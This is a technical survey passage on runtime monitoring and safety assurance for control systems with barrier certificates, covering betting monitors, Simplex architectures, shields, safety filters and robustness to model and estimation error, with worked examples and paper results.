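The formula gives a sufficient number of observations, but far fewer are often enough. At the steepest point with a = 0.25, it gives about 770, while a stake of 0.5 would reach the threshold with 95% probability in about 65. The formula also assumes that the violation persists throughout the period, which is a more serious restriction. It doesn't cover a robot that crosses a short hill and then walks on flat ground.

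### Violations that averages hide

A certificate often fails in one part of the state space and holds with a margin elsewhere. If the monitor sets its stake by averaging all past scores, scores from the regions where the certificate holds can mask the failure. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore compare three ways of weighting past scores: uniformly, with more weight on recent scores ("temporal"), or with more weight on scores from nearby states ("spatial"). A poor choice of weights can delay or prevent detection but does not raise the limit on false alarms, because the proof allows any stake that depends only on the past.

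They ran the three versions with δ = 0.05 on three control systems whose expected changes they could compute exactly: the heating of a building, a pair of connected water tanks, and a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which is a standard controller for linear systems. Each setting has 50 runs. The table gives the number of runs with an alarm and, in brackets, the median number of observations until the alarm where at least half the runs had one.

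| Disturbance | Observations in violation | Mean score there | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, random inflow, probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, random inflow, probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
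| LQR, 5% feedback loss | 100% | 0.010 | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| LQR, 20% feedback loss | 100% | 0.038 | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

The effect of averaging is clearest in the building example. When the building loses 8% of its heating power, the condition fails at a quarter of the observations, but the average score over the run is still negative. The uniform monitor therefore bets little, and it detected the violation in none of the 50 runs. The spatial monitor bets when the building returns to temperatures where earlier scores were positive, and it detected the violation in all 50.

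Weighting can't help when the violation is small and the same everywhere. With a 5% feedback loss in the LQR system, the condition fails at every observation, yet every monitor missed the violation in more than half the runs. The detection formula doesn't strictly apply here, because Gaussian noise can produce scores above 1, but it gives a rough idea of the difficulty. By that formula, detection at a mean score of 0.00955 would take about 525,000 observations, and the runs ended after at most 32,768.

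Recent scores are more informative when a fault is temporary. In an artificial test with such a fault, only one monitor with a single fixed scale, a temporal monitor with a medium memory, raised an alarm in more than half the runs. No weighting performed best in every case, so Giacobbe and colleagues recommend dividing the wealth among several weightings.

The three control systems have polynomial certificates. The experiments on learned certificates used 16 pairs of a neural controller and a neural certificate from earlier work, and disturbed each pair at three strengths, for example with sensor errors or random torques. In tests of whether the certificate's expected value does not rise, the spatial monitor raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs and the other two monitors in about 11%.

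The 43.1% figure is not a detection rate, because Giacobbe and colleagues don't know how many of the runs encountered a violation. To obtain longer runs, they slowed the systems down, scaled the noise and in most cases weakened the controllers, and they did not verify the certificates for these altered dynamics, even without a disturbance. Testing for a faster decrease on the same runs raised the figure to 77.8% or 81.0%, and the other two monitors scored slightly lower. The result suggests that learned certificates, too, tend to fail locally, but the false-alarm and detection rates on neural certificates remain unmeasured.

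### Bets on recent changes

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* concentrates on stochastic barrier functions and a fixed number of steps per run. After each step it multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ·(B(next state) − B(present state)).

Since B can't fall below zero, the wealth stays non-negative as long as λ ≤ 1/B(present state). The monitor requires no other information about the dynamics.

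The stake is the sum of recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, subject to this limit and a fixed cap. If the sum of changes is negative, the monitor stakes nothing. Each step reduces the influence of older changes by 8%, so a change counts half as much after about eight steps. Without this discounting, the sum would equal the present value of B minus its initial value, and a long decrease early in the run would hide a later rise.

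The paper also lets the alarm threshold vary over the run. In a run of K steps, the monitor raises an alarm at step t if the wealth reaches a^(K−t)/α, where α has the same role as δ.

- For a > 1 the threshold starts high and comes down to 1/α. With α = 0.05 and the paper's default setting for 400 steps, it falls from about 1,090 to 20. The limit on false alarms remains 5% for the whole run and is much lower early on.
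- For a < 1 the threshold starts low and rises to 1/α. The paper's setting starts at about 7.4 and allows a false-alarm probability of up to 13.6%.

A threshold that dips below 1/α at any step can't keep the false-alarm probability at or below α for every wealth process. The paper proves this with a wealth process that stays at 1 until that step and then either jumps to the threshold or drops to zero. Lowering the threshold to get earlier alarms therefore gives up the false-alarm guarantee, while a > 1 only makes the monitor more cautious.

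With valid certificates and a constant threshold of 20, the highest alarm rate from any of 1,000 initial states was 0.9%. When an oscillator received an additional random push from step 100 on, its previously valid certificate became invalid. For 82.1% of the initial states, the alarm rate then exceeded the limit for a valid certificate, although none of the million runs left the safe set.

These limits apply to each run separately, because the wealth returns to 1 at the start of each. With a valid certificate and a 5% limit per run, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 independent runs can reach 99%. To keep that chance within 5%, the paper suggests dividing α among the runs, for instance by halving it each time. The tenth run would then need a wealth of 20,480 to raise an alarm, so violations in later runs become harder to detect.

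### A robot arm that leaves its workspace

The most ambitious test uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model controls a simulated arm that has to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a bottle on a rack. A state is unsafe if it lies outside a box around the workspace. For each task, the paper trains a barrier function on 20 normal runs but does not verify it.

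Six kinds of fault, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, produced 180 faulty runs. The arm left the box in 83 of them. When an alarm triggered a protective stop, that number fell to 19. Evaluating the barrier and updating the wealth took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.

Most of the remaining failures happened too quickly for the monitor to catch. In some runs the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated. The threshold also made a large difference. With the low initial threshold, 19 runs still became unsafe, compared with 40 with a constant threshold and 65 with the cautious one.

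There were no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, which is encouraging but still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The low initial threshold also raises the theoretical limit on that rate from the stated α = 0.1 to about 0.27. The stop ended some harmless runs. With the weaker of the two pushing forces, the arm never left the box and completed 12 of 30 tasks without the stop, but only 10 with it.

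### False alarms and missed violations

A sound lookahead monitor never misses a violation within its horizon if its premises hold, but its regions may be so large that it raises a false alarm on every run. A betting monitor limits the probability of a false alarm but gives no general limit on missed violations.

Better statistics can't remove this second gap. Suppose the hill increases the probability of slipping by at most a = 0.001. The robot slips about 200 times in about 800 steps on the hill, and on average the hill causes less than half of one of those slips. No method could reliably tell such a run from one on flat ground. Any monitor that rarely raises an alarm on flat ground must therefore miss most violations of this size.

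The absence of an alarm from a betting monitor therefore means only that the evidence hasn't reached the threshold. The certificate may be valid, or the violation may be small, recent or in a region the system seldom visits. A stronger conclusion requires specifying the violation. For example, the detection formula can rule out, with the stated confidence, a violation that has persisted at a mean score of 0.1 for 4,800 observations.

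A monitor can also miss an unsafe state without missing a violation of the certificate. A valid stochastic barrier function with B(x₀) = 0.16 permits up to 16% of runs to become unsafe. No condition of the certificate fails on those runs, so a betting monitor, which tests only for such failures, is correct to raise no alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* acknowledges that its monitor is not meant to predict unsafe states.

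The lookahead guarantee doesn't carry over easily to stochastic systems, either. With Gaussian noise, no bounded region is certain to contain even the next state, so a monitor's guarantee must allow some probability of error or assume bounded disturbances.

### When the barrier value serves as the wealth

In one special case a betting monitor can't miss an unsafe state. If the stake is always λ = 1/B(present state), each factor becomes the new value of B divided by the old one. In the product everything cancels except

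M = B(x)/B(x₀).

The monitor compares B with its initial value and raises an alarm when B(x) ≥ B(x₀)/α. If B(x₀) ≤ α, this threshold is at most 1. Since B is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first unsafe state it observes.

The paper treats this stake as a baseline and does not draw the conclusion, but the conclusion follows directly. It holds for any dynamics, even if the certificate's third condition is false. The paper guarantees the second condition simply by replacing the network's output with 1 outside the safe set. If the third condition is also true, the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

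For B(x₀) = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the alarm comes at B = 0.4, which may leave some time to react. But the alarm can also come only as the system enters the unsafe set. If B jumps from 0.1 to 1 in a single step, the monitor gives no advance warning. Like any other monitor, it also misses a run that enters and leaves the unsafe set between two observations.

The requirement B(x₀) ≤ α is necessary. Under a valid certificate, the probability of an unsafe run can be as high as B(x₀). In that worst case, a monitor that raises an alarm on every unsafe run has a false-alarm probability of at least B(x₀). If B(x₀) exceeds α, no monitor can guarantee both an alarm on every unsafe run and a false-alarm probability of at most α.

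In the experiments, this simple monitor was less sensitive than the one with adaptive bets. On the oscillator with the additional push, its alarm rate exceeded the permitted level for 18.1% of the initial states, compared with 82.1% for the adaptive monitor. It also loses evidence whenever B falls, so a long quiet period makes a later rise harder to detect. A designer could combine the two monitors by putting half the wealth on each, because the average of the two wealths also obeys Ville's inequality. An unsafe state then still forces an alarm at the constant threshold 1/α if B(x₀) ≤ α/2.

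### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which uses recorded runs, is another way to obtain a statistical guarantee without a model of the noise. Suppose a program predicts a robot's position two seconds ahead, and its errors on 99 recorded runs are known. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the distance between the robot's predicted and actual positions will be no more than the 95th smallest of those errors, with probability at least 95%.

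A monitor can raise an alarm whenever that disc contains an unsafe state. This limits the probability of missing an unsafe state two seconds ahead to 5%, a guarantee more like the lookahead one than the betting one. The false alarm rate depends on how accurate the predictions are.

The assumption about the distribution is the weak point. If a motor wears out after the recordings, the radius may be too small just when the warning matters, unless the method also allows for such changes. The 95% is also an average over all runs, and the rate may be much lower for the few that cross a hill. A betting monitor needs no recorded runs and is meant to detect changes in the system. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* notes that conformal methods don't provide a limit on false alarms that holds at every moment of a run. Giacobbe and colleagues note that predictive monitors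 generally predict only a finite time ahead, whereas a violated certificate can cast doubt on a property with no time limit, such as eventually reaching a target.

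## From alarm to safe state: backup controllers and safety filters

An alarm keeps the system safe only if something, usually a backup controller, acts on it while a safe action still exists. The backup controller must therefore keep the system safe from every state at which an alarm can occur. This is a separate premise, and none of the monitors described so far establishes it.

A valid certificate for the original controller doesn't establish this premise. In the running example, B(x) = 0.64 − x² proves that the controller u = −x is safe. Suppose the backup sets the input to zero, a natural choice for a fail-safe. The system becomes dx/dt = x³, and every run that starts away from zero moves further out. From x = 0.5, it enters the unsafe set after about 1.4 units of time. The original controller would have brought it back to zero, so a false alarm at that point would cause an accident.

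The lookahead theorem guarantees an alarm at least h before a condition fails, but the user chooses h, so someone has to show that the backup needs no more time than h. Statistical alarms don't guarantee any minimum warning time.

### How far ahead a car has to look

A car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that decelerate it at 5 m/s² needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the monitor observes the car every 0.1 seconds and the horizon is the stopping time, each check has to cover 4.2 seconds.

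Suppose the monitor's only information about the controller is that the car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In 4.2 seconds the car could then travel

20 · 4.2 + ½ · 3 · 4.2² ≈ 110 metres.

The monitor therefore raises an alarm for an obstacle 100 metres away, although the car could drive more than half that distance before braking and still stop in time. Better prediction helps only a little, because even if the car is certain to hold its speed, the region extends 84 metres ahead, the distance the car travels in 4.2 seconds.

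A better check determines whether the car could still stop if the controller accelerated it as hard as possible until the next verdict takes effect, 0.2 seconds from now. In that time the car would travel at most 4.1 metres and reach at most 20.6 m/s, and braking from that speed would take another 42.4 metres. An alarm is therefore necessary only if the obstacle is within 46.5 metres.

Both checks rely on the brakes. On ice that allows only 1.5 m/s² of deceleration, stopping takes 133 metres, so even the monitor with a 110-metre lookahead raises its alarm too late and the car hits the obstacle. The alarm is still sound in the sense of the theorem.

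### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture builds the second kind of check into the control system. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple, safe backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the backup in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from colliding with the ground, is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

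Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system safe forever. In each control period, the architecture works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an input.
2. The decision module determines which states this input could lead to before the next decision.
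3. If all of them are safe and the period is certain to end in a recoverable state, the input goes through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe forever, because each period either ends in a recoverable state or runs under the backup. This holds however bad the untrusted controller is, as long as the proof for the backup and the prediction in step 2 are correct. Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough. At 39 metres from a wall, the car will still be safe a tenth of a second later, but braking can't prevent the crash.

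The module can use only states proved recoverable. If that set is small, the backup often takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes such sets offline for several backup controllers and operating conditions, and lets the module choose among them at runtime. On a path-following mobile robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the control period.

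### A switching rule from a barrier function

If B is a verified barrier function for the backup controller, every state with B > 0 is recoverable. Damare and colleagues predict B at the end of the control period with a Taylor polynomial and subtract a bound on the polynomial's error. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state might leave the region where the error bound holds.

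In the running example, let the backup controller be u = −x, with B(x) = 0.64 − x² and a control period of 0.1. The untrusted controller proposes u = 0.3, which pushes the state outwards. A first-degree polynomial has an error of at most 0.033 for |x| ≤ 0.9.

- At x = 0.70, B is 0.150 and changes at the rate −0.900. The prediction is 0.060, so B will be at least 0.027 and the input goes through.
- At x = 0.72, the prediction is 0.025, which is less than the possible error, so the backup takes over.

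The second run would have ended the period at x ≈ 0.793, still inside the set. The switch comes slightly early because of the error bound.

Damare and colleagues allow polynomials of any degree but evaluate them only at the end of the period. This check is enough for degree one if B is positive at the start. A polynomial of higher degree can fall below zero during the period and rise back above it before the end, which their rule would not detect. Checking the polynomial's minimum over the whole period does detect it.

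The rule for switching back does not affect safety. Control returns to the other controller once B is large compared with its rate of change, which keeps the two controllers from alternating at every step. Damare and colleagues applied the design to a small power grid with a neural voltage controller, and report that the grid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

### Backups that nobody has verified

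A backup may itself be too complex to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues verify a plan instead of a controller in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and the backup extends it to a sequence of commands, such as "carry on for one step, then brake to a standstill". The decision module simulates the sequence. If the system would stay safe during the sequence and forever after, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command. Otherwise, it discards the new sequence and executes the next command of the stored one.

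The module therefore always has a plan that is safe from the present state, whatever either controller does. A late result does not compromise safety, because the module keeps following the stored plan. The architecture needs a safe initial plan, an accurate model, and an argument that the system stays safe after the plan's last command. A car can meet the last requirement by standing still, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, for example in a circle that no other aircraft crosses.

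In simulations with F-16 aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart as the backup controller. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. The new architecture kept the three aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500, and kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The half-foot margin is enough in a deterministic simulation when the decision module uses the same model, but wind would use it up immediately. To allow for disturbances, the module has to compute sets of reachable states. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with linear dynamics, but Mehmood and colleagues doubt that an existing tool for nonlinear systems would scale to the 240 state variables of the 15 aircraft.

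### Shielding

A shield checks every action that a controller proposes and replaces any that break a rule. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, for example "at every step, no collision", and an algorithm generates the shield from it. Unlike Simplex, which switches to a second controller, a shield replaces individual actions. If the shield is correct and a suitable action always exists, the controller and shield together never break the rule.

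The recoverability premise is now part of the rule or of the algorithm that generates the shield. A rule that covers only the present action is enough for an agent that can stop instantly. For the car, "do not drive into the wall" would leave the shield without a suitable action at 39 metres, so either the rule must include the stopping distance or the algorithm must account for later steps.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show why testing can't replace such a check. They trained more than 250 neural controllers to steer an agent around obstacles and picked the best five. None of these collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs that would make each one collide.

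A shield that runs at every step is expensive. In these tests it made the controller 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed at most 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore switch it off wherever they have proved the controller's own choice safe:

1. A sampling method divides the inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that are not.
2. A sound verifier checks the regions that are probably safe, and reclassifies any that contain a counterexample.
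3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. An optional step turns the result into a compact logical formula.
5. At runtime the shield is active only in the unsafe regions.

After about two hours of offline verification per controller, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. In a second task, with a robot that had no map, the overhead fell by up to 71%. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal step 2 for that task, so its unshielded regions are safe only with high probability.

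### Filters that correct the input

Simplex replaces the controller's input completely, even if a small change would have been enough. A safety filter looks for the smallest change. At each state it takes the proposed input u_nom and chooses the permitted input u that

minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The constraint is the derivative condition, which is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program. A computer can usually solve it within each control period.

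In the running example with α(s) = s, let the proposed input again be 0.3. At x = 0.3 the condition allows any input up to 0.89, so the filter changes nothing. At x = 0.7 the condition is

−1.4(0.343 + u) + 0.15 ≥ 0,

which allows inputs up to −0.236. The filter applies −0.236, while the backup u = −x would have applied −0.7.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists three premises for the resulting guarantee. B must satisfy its condition under the actual input limits, the program must have a solution at every state along the run, and the set B ≥ 0 must contain no unsafe states.

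### When no permitted input is enough

The first two premises can fail even if B is a valid certificate for some controller. The controller u = −x applies inputs of magnitude up to 0.8 in the set |x| ≤ 0.8. Suppose the motor can only deliver |u| ≤ 0.5. At x = 0.8, even u = −0.5 leaves the state moving outwards at a rate of 0.012. The derivative condition fails for every permitted input, so the quadratic program has no solution and the filter returns no input.

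Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for this. Write the condition as a·u ≥ b, where a and b depend on the state. As in offline verification, only the ends of each input's range matter, so the largest possible value of the left-hand side is

M = Σᵢ max(aᵢ·u_min,i, aᵢ·u_max,i),

and a solution exists if and only if b ≤ M. At x = 0.8, b is 0.8192 and M is 0.8.

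The test is useful because an ordinary solver may also fail for numerical reasons. A better solver might fix that, but it won't help if the motor is too weak. Autenrieb and colleagues also compute the correction itself in a bounded number of steps. Suppose two motors with equal effect and equal weight must together add 1.5 to a·u, and the first can add at most 0.5. An even split of 0.75 each is impossible, so the algorithm fixes the first at 0.5 and gives the remaining 1.0 to the second. With n inputs that start within their limits, this takes at most n passes. Rounding errors can still spoil the result, so a separate check classifies it as proven feasible, proven infeasible or unresolved.

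The program may have a solution now but not later. In the running example, with |u| ≤ 0.5, it has a solution up to |x| ≈ 0.796, but the motor can't hold the system beyond |x| ≈ 0.794, where x³ exceeds 0.5. At x = 0.795 the filter still returns an input that satisfies the condition, but within 0.3 units of time the state drifts to where no such input exists. Autenrieb and colleagues note that their test does not cover future states.

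Designers often add a slack variable so that the program has a solution even when no permitted input satisfies the condition. The slack lets the program violate the condition in exchange for a penalty in the objective. The filter then always returns an input, but that input may be unsafe. At x = 0.7 with u_nom = 0.3, adding the square of the slack to the objective changes the filter's output from −0.236 to −0.05. This violates the condition, although the permitted input −0.236 would have satisfied it. Multiplying the penalty by 100 moves the output to −0.233. A positive slack therefore doesn't prove that the motor is too weak to satisfy the condition.

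The remedy is to use a smaller set, such as the one where B(x) = 0.6 − x² is nonnegative. At every state in this set, some input with |u| ≤ 0.5 satisfies the condition, so the program always has a solution for runs that start and stay there. Verifying a control barrier function offline with the true input limits proves that such an input exists throughout the set. Without that proof, the filter needs its own backup for when it returns no input, and the recoverability premise applies again.

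### Filters built on unverified networks

Many filters use an unverified neural network for B. The filter enforces whatever inequality the network defines, even where the network is wrong. If B is positive at an unsafe state, the filter may steer the system into it. For example, the constant function B(x) = 1 meets the derivative condition everywhere, so a filter that uses it never changes an input.

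The filter can also make these errors more likely to matter, because changing the inputs takes the system to states that may be rare in the training data, where the network is least reliable. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) address this by adding a loss term that lowers B at states reached by random actions, so the filter tends to avoid unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. They report better safety than earlier methods in four simulated environments but acknowledge that learned filters lack the guarantees of verified ones.

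### A neural Hamilton–Jacobi filter

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) combines a verified network with a verified backup controller. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns to each state x a value V(x), the worst violation of the safety constraint on the run that starts there. If V(x) ≤ 0, the run never violates the constraint, so the signs are the reverse of those for B. Computing V exactly is infeasible in high dimensions, so Clement and colleagues train a ReLU network instead and verify two conditions for a fixed backup controller: every state with V ≤ 0 is safe, and the backup leads from every such state to another such state.

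At each step the filter computes the next state under the proposed input. If V is at most zero there, the filter applies the input, and otherwise the backup controller acts. Either way the next state has V ≤ 0, so a system that starts in the certified set stays there forever. This is the Simplex architecture with one-step lookahead. The filter always returns an input because it has no optimisation problem to solve.

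To train V, Clement and colleagues search for whole regions of violations and draw counterexamples from them. An earlier method followed gradients to single states. The table compares the two methods, with figures averaged over three random seeds. "Coverage" is the share of states that the certified set contains, out of all those from which the backup stayed safe for 100 simulated steps.

| System | State variables | Coverage, earlier method | Time | Coverage, new method | Time |
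|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | – | timeout | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

The new method was faster on every system, but the earlier method's times varied so much on the unicycle and the robot arm that three seeds are too few to estimate the size of the gain there reliably. The certified set grew substantially only for the robot arm, and it shrank slightly for the cart. At 45% coverage, the filter overrides the controller at the edge of a certified set that leaves out more than half of the states from which the backup would probably have kept the system safe.

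The safety proof assumes that a learned model exactly matches the backup's real effect on the system at every state in the certified set. This model is a ReLU network that imitates the closed-loop dynamics under the backup, and such a network will rarely match a nonlinear system exactly. The filter checks proposed inputs with the known dynamics, so the mismatch affects only the steps on which the backup acts, but those are the steps where the system depends on it. Clement and colleagues suggest verifying the second condition with a margin, though they did not include one in their verification. If V has Lipschitz constant 2 and the model's error is at most 0.01, for example, the backup would have to lead to states with V ≤ −0.02 in the model.

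Tests of the filter on the model racing car began in a physics simulator with sensor errors, a steering delay and random obstacles. The original controller collided in all five runs, and the backup alone collided in four. With the filter, the car had no collisions, and the backup or the brakes intervened on 58% of steps on average. The physical car then drove around six obstacles on a previously unseen track.

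The backup collided four times, although a verified backup can't collide from a certified state if the premises of the proof hold. In those runs, the car either started outside the certified set, left it, or did not behave like the verified model, which assumes a free corridor of constant width and no steering delay. The filter in these tests also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified set. Braking is not part of the safety proof, and the verified model does not include the car's speed. Clement and colleagues did not test the brakes without the certificate, so the tests do not show how many of the five safe runs were due to the certificate. Five runs without a collision are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 45%.

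## Where the proof and the running system differ

The simulated racing car in the previous section had a steering delay, but its verified model had none. A proof applies to the model's equations, which no running system matches exactly. The real dynamics deviate from the model, the controller works with an estimate of the state and updates the control input only at intervals, and the computer rounds its numbers. The verifier that accepted the certificate may also contain a bug.

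### Model error

Let the true system be dx/dt = F(x) + d, where d is an unknown error that may vary over time but never exceeds ε in size. B then changes at the rate ∇B(x)·F(x) + ∇B(x)·d. In the worst case d points directly against the gradient and lowers this rate by ε‖∇B(x)‖. The derivative condition therefore holds for the true system if, at every state with B(x) ≥ 0, the model satisfies

∇B(x)·F(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ ε‖∇B(x)‖.

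For B(x) = 0.64 − x² in the running example, the margin for model error is smallest at the boundary states x = ±0.8. At x = 0.8 the Lie derivative is 0.4608, the gradient has size 1.6 and α(B) is zero, so the proof still holds for errors up to 0.4608/1.6 = 0.288. The model moves inwards at this same speed there, so a larger error could push the system out of the set.

A different certificate for the same controller may allow a larger error. The boundary of B(x) = 0.36 − x² is at |x| = 0.6, where the Lie derivative is again 0.4608. But the gradient's magnitude there is only 1.2, so this proof holds for errors up to 0.384. If one certificate fails the margin test, that therefore doesn't show that the controller is unsafe under that error.

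Adding the margin always weakens what a Lyapunov function can guarantee. For V(x) = x², the decrease condition becomes |x|(1 − x²) > ε, which fails near the target for any positive ε. With ε = 0.02, the proof shows only that runs get to within about 0.02 of the target. The controller from the section on offline proof, which has a constant error of 0.02, does settle about that far from the target.

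An offline verifier can easily include the margin, which adds only one term to bound, but finding a justifiable value of ε is harder.

At runtime, the effect depends on the monitor. CertPM measures how B changes on the real system, so it needs no model. A lookahead monitor uses a model to predict future states, so it has to widen its region to allow for prediction error. If F has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between the predicted and true states after time t is at most ε(eᴸᵗ − 1)/L. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.8 after 2.2 units of time. A region that would have been a single point is then 1.6 wide, as wide as the whole certified set, and verifying it takes about as much work as the offline proof.

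### Training certificates to tolerate errors

In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train certificates that leave such a margin. Their systems move in discrete steps, and an unknown perturbation of size at most δ shifts the state after each step. The certificate V is low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, and it falls by at least a fixed amount m at every step until the system reaches its goal. The robust version requires V to be lower than its current value at every state within δ of the predicted next state.

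If V has Lipschitz constant L, the shift raises V by at most Lδ. A certificate that falls by m in the model therefore falls by at least m − Lδ in reality. Lδ corresponds to ε‖∇B(x)‖ above, except that it uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at each state.

Wang and colleagues compare three training methods. The first keeps L small by penalising the product of the norms of the weight matrices. The second adds Lδ to the decrease required in the loss. The third uses gradient ascent on V to search for the worst perturbation of each next state. After training, they use the verifier Marabou to search for the largest δ at which the robust conditions still hold. The table gives means and standard deviations over five trials.

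| Training | Inverted pendulum | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 ± 0.0012 | 0.0086 ± 0.0009 |
| Small Lipschitz constant | 0.0072 ± 0.0017 | 0.0163 ± 0.0012 |
| Larger required decrease | 0.0062 ± 0.0022 | 0.0154 ± 0.0016 |
| Worst-case search | 0.0081 ± 0.0004 | 0.0124 ± 0.0010 |

The best method nearly doubles the tolerated perturbation on each system. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 4.6 times" comes from its main comparison on the pendulum, where the bound rose by 460%, from 0.0015 to 0.0084. But the five trials suggest that the ordinary certificate in this comparison was unusually weak.

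With the settings for that pendulum certificate, the Lipschitz argument alone would guarantee a δ of only about 0.0012, a seventh of what Marabou certified by checking the robust condition directly. The Lipschitz argument also fails at the edge of the unsafe set, because Wang and colleagues replace the network's output with 1.2 at unsafe states, so V jumps there and has no Lipschitz constant.

Their simulations also show that random testing can greatly underestimate the worst case. Random perturbations of up to 0.05 never caused a failure on either system, even with ordinary training. But perturbations of up to only 0.01, chosen to raise V, made the pendulum controller with ordinary training fail in 61% of runs.

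The method covers only perturbations of the state, and Wang and colleagues leave errors in the observations and in the controller's output to future work. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) allow for both disturbances and uncertain dynamics. They train a controller together with a dissipativity certificate, which limits how strongly disturbances can affect the system's performance, and verify the result with alpha-beta-CROWN. The certified region was up to 78 times larger than with a linear matrix inequality method they derived for comparison.

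A fixed ε has to cover the worst conditions, so it makes the controller too cautious the rest of the time. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) instead learn the disturbance during operation, such as the effect of wind or a payload on a drone. They use conformal prediction to estimate how wrong the learned model may be, and the controller becomes less cautious as data accumulate. This guarantee holds only with a stated probability and still requires assumptions about how fast the dynamics can change.

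### Estimated states

The proofs assume that the controller computes its input from the true state x. A real controller has only an estimate x̂ from its sensors and applies π(x̂). If the estimate is off by at most r and π has Lipschitz constant L_π, the input is off by at most L_π·r. Since g(x) multiplies the input, the derivative condition needs the margin

‖∇B(x)g(x)‖·L_π·r.

In the running example g and L_π are both 1, so the proof survives estimates that are off by up to 0.288.

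This works if someone can guarantee r for the whole run. Otherwise, the designer can treat the estimation error as part of the state and verify a certificate for the controller and the estimator together. An estimator with as many variables as the system then doubles the number of state variables, which makes verification much harder. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on a planar quadrotor whose controller receives sensor outputs instead of the full state. Its training method cut verification time by a factor of more than 11 compared with the counterexample loop, and the region from which the system provably stabilises was 164 times larger.

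A runtime monitor has to work with the same estimate. If B has Lipschitz constant L_B, the true value B(x) may be lower than B(x̂) by as much as L_B·r, so the monitor should raise an alarm when B(x̂) falls below L_B·r, which is 0.08 in the running example for r = 0.05. A lookahead monitor has to start from every state within r of the estimate, and this uncertainty can grow by a factor of eᴸᵗ over the horizon.

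### Held inputs

A digital controller computes an input, holds it until the next update, and so keeps reacting to a state that the system has already left. Suppose that the state on which the input is based is never older than T, counting both the update interval and the computing time. If the system moves at a speed of at most S, the state has changed by at most S·T, and the margin becomes

‖∇B(x)g(x)‖·L_π·S·T.

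S must bound the speed under the held input, which can differ from the speed in the original closed loop. In the running example, let q be the distance moved since the last update. The original system never moves faster than 0.385 while |x| ≤ 1, and the outdated input adds at most q to that speed. So q grows at a rate of at most 0.385 + q, and after time T it is at most 0.385(eᵀ − 1). This bound stays below 0.288 for update intervals up to about 0.55.

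The true limit is higher. Starting from x = 0.8 with the input held at −0.8, the state passes the target and leaves the certified set on the other side after about 2.15 units of time.

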